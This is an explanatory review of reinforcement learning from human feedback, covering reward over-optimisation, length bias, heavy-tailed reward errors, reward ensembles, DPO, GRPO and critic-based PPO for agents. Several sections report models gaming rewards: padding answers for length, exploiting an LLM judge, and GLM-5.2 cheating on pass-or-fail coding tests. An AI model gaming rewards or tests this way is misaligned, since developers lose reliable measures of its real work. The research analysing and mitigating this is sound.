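Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy.

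Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but not beyond a certain length. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never drop.

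### Does a KL penalty improve the trade-off?

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several KL penalty coefficients. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so it widened the gap between them. It affected the gold score only by making the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect as stopping the run early.

They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. Even if it holds, the penalty is still useful, since a run that settles at a moderate distance is easier to manage than one that someone must stop at the right moment. But developers can't see a gold score in a real run, so they still need human ratings to find the right distance.

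PPO's limit on each update also slows the growth of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues observed that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but did not know why.

### Longer answers, higher scores

Length is the best-documented weakness of reward models. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. To find out how much of the gain came from length, they compared the rewards of SFT and PPO answers of similar length. They also ran PPO with a reward that ignored content:

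reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, any 117-token answer would score 0.75. Language models simulating human judges then compared each model's answers with the SFT model's.

| | WebGPT's questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT → PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
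| Win rate, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward that only counted tokens did about as well as a trained reward model. The judges' preference for long answers may explain part of this, but not all, because on two of the three tasks the models trained on the length reward beat the longest of eight SFT answers while writing shorter ones. The KL penalty seems to have helped. Without it, the models trained on length wrote longer answers on those two tasks but won only 53% and 51% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to add descriptive detail instead.

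Reducing the bias towards longer answers was difficult. Tripling the KL coefficient cut the average answer to WebGPT's questions from 230 tokens to 120 but did not shorten the conversational answers. The judges preferred ordinary PPO to this version on all three tasks. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped PPO from learning on two tasks. The researchers also balanced the preference data so that longer answers no longer won more often. On WebGPT's questions, this lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that the original reward model had learned little besides length.

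A reward model can also learn the labellers' choices correctly when those choices don't reflect what the researchers want. The models trained by Ziegler and colleagues produced mostly copied summaries, which labellers liked but the researchers didn't want. The researchers suspect that some labellers may have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying did keep the summaries truthful: 26 of 30 Reddit summaries were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained by imitation.

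### When the errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue that a KL penalty offers no protection in some cases. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

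The policy in the proof behaves almost exactly like the reference model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. Suppose it exceeds a threshold t with probability 10/t, which raises the average reward by at least 10. The cost in KL depends on how rare such scores were to begin with:

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL if it was t^(−3) (heavy tail) | KL if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
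|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain in reward with a penalty that shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. If true quality is light-tailed, almost all of that gain is error, because at least 99% of the answers are no better or worse than before.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that PPO will find them. In the first row, the reference model would produce a suitable answer once in a billion attempts, and InstructGPT's whole run sampled only 256,000 answers. PPO could still reach such a policy gradually if smaller errors led towards larger ones. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and divergence would grow during training.

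Current reward models also seem to be light-tailed. The researchers examined two open ones. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. Its results on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor model of what a policy writes. The researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences, but using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores.

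A bounded reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, avoids heavy tails. But cutting off extreme rewards can cause a new error when the extremes reflect real outcomes. For example, if a trading program's rewards have upper and lower limits, they don't distinguish between large gains or losses beyond those limits.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty improves true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so at least one of these assumptions probably failed, and Kwa and colleagues suspect it was independence. Errors can do damage even if they average zero at every level of quality. For example, if only mediocre answers receive noisy scores, the highest scores will all belong to mediocre answers. Dependence between error and quality seems a more realistic worry for today's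 reward models than heavy tails.

### Combining several reward models

A group of reward models should be harder to exploit than a single one if the models make different mistakes. If three models score a bad answer 2.0, 1.8 and −1.0, using the lowest score removes the incentive to write it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two cautious ways of combining scores, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes as taking the lowest score or lowering the reward when the scores diverge. These methods substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially when the preference labels were noisy.

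In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found limits to this approach using real human preferences. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about answers from a policy trained against one of them. Models with different pretraining disagreed more, so groups of five with different pretraining worked better than groups that shared it. Both kinds of group worked better than a single model.

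None of the groups of reward models eliminated reward hacking, because all the models in a group shared some errors. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and assistants overused stock formats. If all three models in the example had scored the bad answer near 2, no way of combining their scores would have helped. Multiple pretraining runs are also expensive, and most developers have only one.

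### Keeping the reward model up to date

Another remedy is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during each summarisation run. In about two thirds of comparisons, labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those produced with a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs. For the simpler task of continuing stories, retraining made no difference. Collecting labels during training also made quality control harder, and the researchers blame this for their not noticing that labellers were rewarding copying.

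Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that retraining the reward model could help a lot. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model, the gold score rises by b × d × log k. In the earlier example, four stages would raise the peak score from 1.48 to 3.53. This prediction assumes that the distances add up and that every new reward model is as good as the first. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

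Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the cost of new labels by reweighting the old ones. After a number of policy updates, they retrain the reward model and multiply each pair's loss by

w = [π(chosen) / π_SFT(chosen)] × [π(rejected) / π_SFT(rejected)]

If the policy has become twice as likely to write the chosen answer and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times as much in the reward model's training. Training therefore gives more weight to the kind of answers the policy now writes. This matters when the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, because it most needs to be accurate on those answers.

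The method beat ordinary PPO and DPO on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but its weights can become extreme. At a divergence of 10 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the SFT model, so a few pairs could dominate the loss. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound gets looser as the largest weight grows. Reweighting also can't add information about answers the SFT model never wrote, where Gao and colleagues expect the worst errors.

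### Rewards that a program can check

Replacing the reward model with a program removes errors learned from preferences, but the program's test is still a proxy. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai trained with PPO in 2026, cheated on pass-or-fail coding tasks more often than its predecessor. It did so even though a score of 0 or 1 has no heavy tail, so bounding the reward does not prevent reward hacking.

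Automated checks work best when passing the test is nearly the same as doing the task, as with the final answer to a maths problem. Even then, many systems give extra reward for correct formatting, and a policy can learn the format instead of the maths. No program can fully check tone, tact or harmlessness, so developers still need human or AI judgements for these.

### Over-optimisation without PPO

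Switching to GRPO does not solve the problem, because removing the critic does not make the reward more accurate. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school maths with a variant of GRPO, using another language model as the judge. The judge had the correct answers, but the policy still learned to exploit it, and true performance collapsed.

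At the same time, the policy's gradient grew sharply. The researchers think that hacked rewards often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change to the answer changes the score a lot. They therefore penalised large gradients, which prevented the collapse and worked better than a KL penalty across their tests. Their theory assumes continuous actions rather than tokens, and the penalty does not protect against a reward model that is wrong over a broad range of answers.

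DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it learns from the same limited preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained with DPO and similar methods also improve and then decline as they move away from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the decline can begin before the first pass through the preference data ends.

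## Do simpler methods do as well as PPO?

PPO-based RLHF keeps four models in memory, generates new answers throughout training and depends on a critic that can make training fail. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reward model, the critic and the sampling. Leave-one-out REINFORCE and GRPO still sample and score answers, but replace the critic with an average of those scores. Whether these simpler methods perform worse than PPO depends a good deal on how long the task is and how much compute each attempt takes.

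### DPO: preferences without sampling

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from the formula that links the reward to π*, the best policy under the KL penalty:

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z cancels. Putting the trained policy π in place of π* gives

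m = β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

loss = −log σ(m)

This is the loss for training a reward model, with β times a log-ratio replacing each score. The answers are already in the dataset, so DPO can use ordinary gradient descent without sampling new ones. It needs only the policy and the reference model, which take 126 GB at 7 billion parameters by the 16-byte count, half of PPO's 252 GB.

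The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which leaves a loophole. Suppose three answers are possible, and the dataset only compares A with B:

| Answer | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| B, rejected | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| C, not in the dataset | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Both policies make A four times as probable as B, so at β = 0.1 both have a loss of 0.626, down from 0.693 at the start. But policy 2 mostly writes C, which nobody has judged. PPO would sample C often from policy 2, and the reward model would score it. The KL penalty would also be larger for policy 2, whose divergence from the reference model is 0.46, compared with 0.12 for policy 1. If the reward model overrates C, however, PPO can also produce a policy that writes C.

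### Comparing DPO with PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues proved that, in an idealised setting, every policy PPO can reach from a set of preferences also minimises DPO's loss. But some policies that PPO cannot reach also minimise DPO's loss, because that loss allows policies to favour answers outside the dataset.

Their experiments covered dialogue, safety and programming, and PPO did best overall. On the preference data from the Safe RLHF project, DPO applied to Alpaca gave safe answers about 55% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers first, so that it resembled the data more closely, raised this to about 72%. PPO exceeded 99%, as did a version of DPO that repeatedly generated new answers and labelled them with a reward model.

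The gap was wider in competitive programming. A 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the CodeContests problems when allowed to submit ten of 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters. DPO failed to produce working programs. PPO had an advantage because it could use test results from every new program the model wrote, while DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs. PPO's results also depended on normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly followed the policy, so a less careful PPO run might not have done better.

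*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues, found a smaller difference in the same year. The team varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in experiments with Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model. PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. A developer with a limited budget might therefore gain more from better data than from switching to PPO.

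On vision-language models, Zhang and colleagues' comparison had no clear winner.

Fresh samples probably explain part of PPO's advantage where it has one. They show the policy's current mistakes, including any shift of probability to answers like C. Repeated rounds of DPO also provide this benefit, without PPO's clipped loss.

### Replacing the critic with an average

In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued that language models don't need most of PPO's safeguards. Policies for robots and games start from random weights, and one bad update can ruin them. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so noisy gradients should do less damage. In their experiments, PPO worked best with λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved the results.

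They therefore went back to REINFORCE, treating the whole answer as one action. For each prompt, the policy writes k answers, and each answer's baseline is the average reward of the others:

A_i = R_i − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

The method keeps the KL penalty in the reward but drops the clipped loss and the critic.

A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with the simpler method, using four answers per prompt, reached a win rate of 77.9% on Reddit summaries, compared with 67.6% for PPO. The PPO figure may understate what PPO can do, because Huang and colleagues' PPO model of the same size beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, although with a different judge. The tests also used short answers. Part of the argument for the simpler method fails in the long reasoning runs described earlier, where PPO did better with λ below 1 than with λ = 1.

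GRPO keeps more of PPO. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in 2024, in *DeepSeekMath*. It computes one advantage per answer,

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

gives it to every token in that answer, and applies PPO's clipped loss.

Suppose four answers to a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Leave-one-out | GRPO without the division | GRPO |
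|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Each wrong answer | 0 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. With 16 answers, a correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87 if it is the only one, but 1 if it is one of eight. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

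After DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1, most open-source developers gave up on critics, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to save memory, keep the code simple and avoid unreliable value estimates. These are the parts of PPO that each method keeps:

| Method | Clipped loss | Critic | KL penalty | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
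| PPO-based RLHF | Yes | Yes | In the reward | Yes |
| DPO | No | No | Built into the preference loss | No |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | No | No, average of the other answers | In the reward | Yes |
| GRPO | Yes | No, group average | In the loss, or omitted | Yes |

### Why long agent sessions are hard to compare

A coding agent may read files, edit them and run tests for hundreds of turns before it gets a single reward. Group comparison has several problems with such sessions.

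One drawback of GRPO is that it can't compute an advantage until every session in the group has finished. Suppose seven of eight sessions take ten minutes, the last takes an hour, and the policy updates every five minutes. By the time training can use the seven short sessions, the policy has been updated ten times since they finished.

Another difficulty is that sessions can be split into pieces. When the text gets too long for the model's context window, the software asks the model to summarise its progress and continues from the summary. An agent may also hand part of the work to a copy of itself. These pieces share a final reward but start from different text, so it is unclear what an average over them means. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, this is why Z.ai switched from GRPO, which it used for earlier GLM models, to PPO for GLM-5.2.

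GRPO gives every token in a session the same advantage. If an agent finds the bug in turn 20 and breaks the program in turn 180, GRPO penalises the useful search as much as the bad edit.

### One attempt per task

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Z.ai used in training GLM-5.2. The policy attempts each task once, and training can use the attempt as soon as it ends. The method uses a critic to supply the baseline, as PPO does. In place of PPO's clipped loss, it masks any token whose probability ratio falls outside a fixed interval, whether the advantage is positive or negative.

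With only one attempt per task, a bad critic does a lot of harm, so most of the design concerns the critic:

- The researchers pretrain it on a large amount of data before the policy starts to learn.
- It takes two gradient steps for every step the policy takes.
- Its attention layers stay frozen. The researchers had traced its unusually large gradients mainly to those layers.
- Advantages skip over text the model didn't write. If a command produces 2,000 tokens of output, the formula compares the critic's prediction at the end of the command with its prediction at the start of the model's next action.

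The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths with a Python tool and, separately, on software engineering. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source projects. The scores are accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Before RL | GRPO | GRPO with masking | Single rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3 | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
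| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0 | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

On the maths tests, masking added 8 to 16 points to GRPO's scores. Without it, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Switching to single rollouts with a critic added about 4 more points, so most of the improvement over standard GRPO came from masking, which GRPO can also use. The 2.8-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is 14 of 500 tasks, which could be chance, but the single-rollout method led on all five tests, and that is stronger evidence than any one result.

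Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the critic. With one critic step per policy step, accuracy fell to 95.0% on AIME and 69.8% on BeyondAIME, where GRPO with masking scored higher. Training all of the critic's weights lowered the AIME score to 90.6%. Replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt lowered accuracy to 79.8% on AIME and 55.3% on BeyondAIME.

A critic can also adapt when the goal changes. In a simulated writing task, the reward first favoured a cute style, then a melodramatic one, then a classical one. A policy with a critic recovered faster after each change than one that used the average of the last 128 rewards instead, because that average still reflected the old preference.

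### Training on summarised sessions

Z.ai also used CompactionRL in training GLM-5.2. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains the model's summaries as well as its actions, using the final reward for both. A summary that leaves out a file path or an error message can make all the later steps go wrong. In one test, the same agent solved 49.0% of tasks with the worst of three summarising models and 55.5% with the best.

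Treating each piece of a session separately would put the final reward at the end of every piece, as though an early summary had come just before success. To correct this, the method multiplies each piece's advantages by (γλ)^N, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later pieces. With γ = 1, λ = 0.99999 and 50,000 later tokens, the factor is 0.61.

The researchers compared CompactionRL with SUPO, a GRPO-based method that also trains on summaries. They used a GLM model with 106 billion parameters, 200 of the SWE-bench tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line:

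| Version | SWE-bench Verified, subset | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| SUPO | 61.8 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 |
| CompactionRL without equal weight for every token | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| CompactionRL without the correction for later pieces | 63.0 | 22.5 |

The critic-based method did clearly better. But weighting every piece equally, instead of every token, removed nearly all of the gain, even with the critic still in place.

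### A critic with hindsight

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) gives three reasons for choosing PPO to train a coding agent. Split sessions make group baselines hard to define, a critic can use information that the policy doesn't have, and token-level advantages can penalise a single bad tool call without penalising the whole session.

During training, KAT-Coder's critic receives extra information that the policy does not, which may include later turns, test results and even the final reward. Developers discard the critic after training. The extra information is meant to make the critic's predictions more accurate, but too much of it can remove the training signal. If this information reveals that a session succeeded, the critic can predict 1 at every token, which makes every advantage zero. Wei and colleagues point out that the policy gradient stays unbiased if the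 extra information is independent of the current action, given the text so far. A reference solution written in advance meets that condition, but the result of the agent's own work does not. KAT-Coder's reward rose steadily during training, so the critic cannot have removed the whole signal.

Wei and colleagues also tested how much it helps to give the critic extra information. In maths training, a critic that saw the reference solution explained 97% of the variation in reward at the last token, compared with 53% for a critic that didn't. Yet the resulting policies differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems. Better predictions near the end of an answer may come too late to matter much.

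The KwaiKAT team's experience also suggests caution about blaming the algorithm for a failed run. They first blamed the reinforcement learning method for their training crashes and spent considerable effort tuning it. An audit then found that about 16% of sessions contained a fault in the sandbox, the isolated computer environment where the agent works. Some of these faults reversed the reward. After the team reduced the error rate to below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often.

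### Results that favour neither method

GRPO's group comparison can still work on split sessions. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained agents through OpenClaw and Claude Code, two programs that manage an agent's tools and context. They gave every usable piece of a session the same reward and counted shared text only once. Each update used eight attempts at each of 32 tasks for GRPO, and one attempt at each of 256 tasks for PPO. Both methods trained stably for 200 to 400 steps and ended with broadly similar scores. Their PPO used the critic only as a baseline (λ = 1).

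The cost of preparing a critic also matters. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, rebuilt the single-rollout method without pretraining the critic, because Z.ai's critic was not public. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on three years of AIME problems:

| Training steps | Maths in a single answer | Maths with a Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | GRPO ahead by 9.9 points | GRPO ahead by 6.0 points |
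| 500 | GRPO ahead by 1.7 points | Single rollouts ahead by 1.4 points |

When the policy began to learn, the critic's predictions were worse than guessing the average. Once the critic had improved, it helped more on the multi-turn task, although its lead of 1.4 points is small for a set of 90 problems.

The researchers then combined the two approaches. Training starts with groups of eight answers, which give the policy a usable signal while the critic learns. Once the critic can reliably tell good answers from bad ones, training switches to single rollouts. At step 500, this hybrid averaged 67.0% on single answers and 64.6% with the tool, compared with 63.6% and 61.8% for GRPO. It may suit developers who can't afford to pretrain a critic.

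### When does a critic pay for itself?

Most of these comparisons used a single batch size, meaning the number of rollouts per policy update. Wei and colleagues varied it in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. All runs used the same masked loss, so the experiment compares PPO's and GRPO's advantage estimates without PPO's clipping. The language-model runs had no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

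Their explanation is about the direction of the gradient. GRPO's gradient points the right way on average but is noisy. PPO's critic usually reduces the noise, but its errors can turn the average gradient slightly away from the right direction. If B is the batch size, the expected agreement with the true gradient is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the agreement an unlimited batch would reach and ν measures the noise. An agreement of 1 means exactly the right direction. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000:

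| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 8,192 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Larger batches average out the noise but don't remove the errors of PPO's critic, so GRPO does better than PPO above a batch size of about 2,170. Longer tasks should raise this threshold, because one final reward multiplies the gradients of more actions. In a simulated running task, GRPO's noise rose from 144 to 4,032 as the task's length grew from 5 actions to 200.

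The control experiments mostly followed this pattern. PPO led at the smallest batch sizes except on the shortest and simplest task, balancing a pendulum for five actions. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. Against a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic, GRPO took the lead on the pendulum at a batch size of 4 for 5 actions, 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200 actions.

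For language models, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and a 4-billion-parameter one to work at a command line for up to 64 turns. They used the length-dependent λ from VAPO, in which a larger α means less reliance on the critic's intermediate predictions. The scores are averages over five maths tests and two terminal tests:

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
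|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO's lead disappeared as batches grew, though it lasted to larger batch sizes on the terminal tasks than in maths. With α = 0.1, which makes PPO rely much more on the critic, it reached only 46.9 in maths at the largest batch size. Hou and colleagues used batches of 128 in their single-rollout experiments, and these results suggest a critic would help at that size. The draw in *ClawGym II*, at 256 rollouts, fits this pattern less well.

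Using a critic can save a lot of computation. On the terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 scored 33.8 using an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9. The figure for PPO leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which several runs can share. Even with those hours added, PPO used less than half as much computation as GRPO. But at batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computation. These estimates don't include the processors that run the sandboxes. More sessions need more of this processing, so including it would favour small batches.

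The terminal results come from one training run per setting, compared with three for maths. The errors reported for the terminal results cover repeated tests of the finished model, not differences between training runs, which can be substantial. Both language models were small. The maths and terminal experiments also differed in too many ways to show that length alone delayed GRPO. The control experiments provide better evidence on length because they changed it within the same task.

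### Which models use which method?

GRPO is still in use. DeepSeek kept it for DeepSeek-V3.2 in late 2025, and Song and colleagues chose it in 2026 to train one model through OpenClaw and Claude Code together. Critic models have returned, mainly for training coding agents. KAT-Coder-V2.5 uses PPO, and SemiAnalysis lists single-rollout optimisation among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. Because these examples come from developers who publish their methods, they can't show how common either approach is among the leading commercial models.

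### What follows for safety training?

The comparisons between DPO and PPO include safety data, but the evidence for bringing back the critic comes almost entirely from maths, coding and computer tasks. Hou and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to RLHF outside agent tasks.

Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests usually involves short answers with one score each. Short answers take little compute to generate, so batches can be large, and GRPO or leave-one-out REINFORCE should then do about as well as PPO. PPO's critic would not correct a reward model that scores needless refusals too highly, and it would not help much once failures are rare. If a model behaves safely 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight answers to a prompt will contain only safe answers, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. A good critic would already predict the scores of safe answers,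 so their advantages in PPO would also be close to zero.

The case for a critic is stronger when an agent does one harmful thing during hours of work, such as deleting a user's files. GRPO would make every action in that session less probable. A critic could assign most of the penalty to the deletion, provided the reward reflects the harm and the critic has learned to predict a lower reward after such an action. Coding benchmarks can't test this because they check only whether the finished program works.
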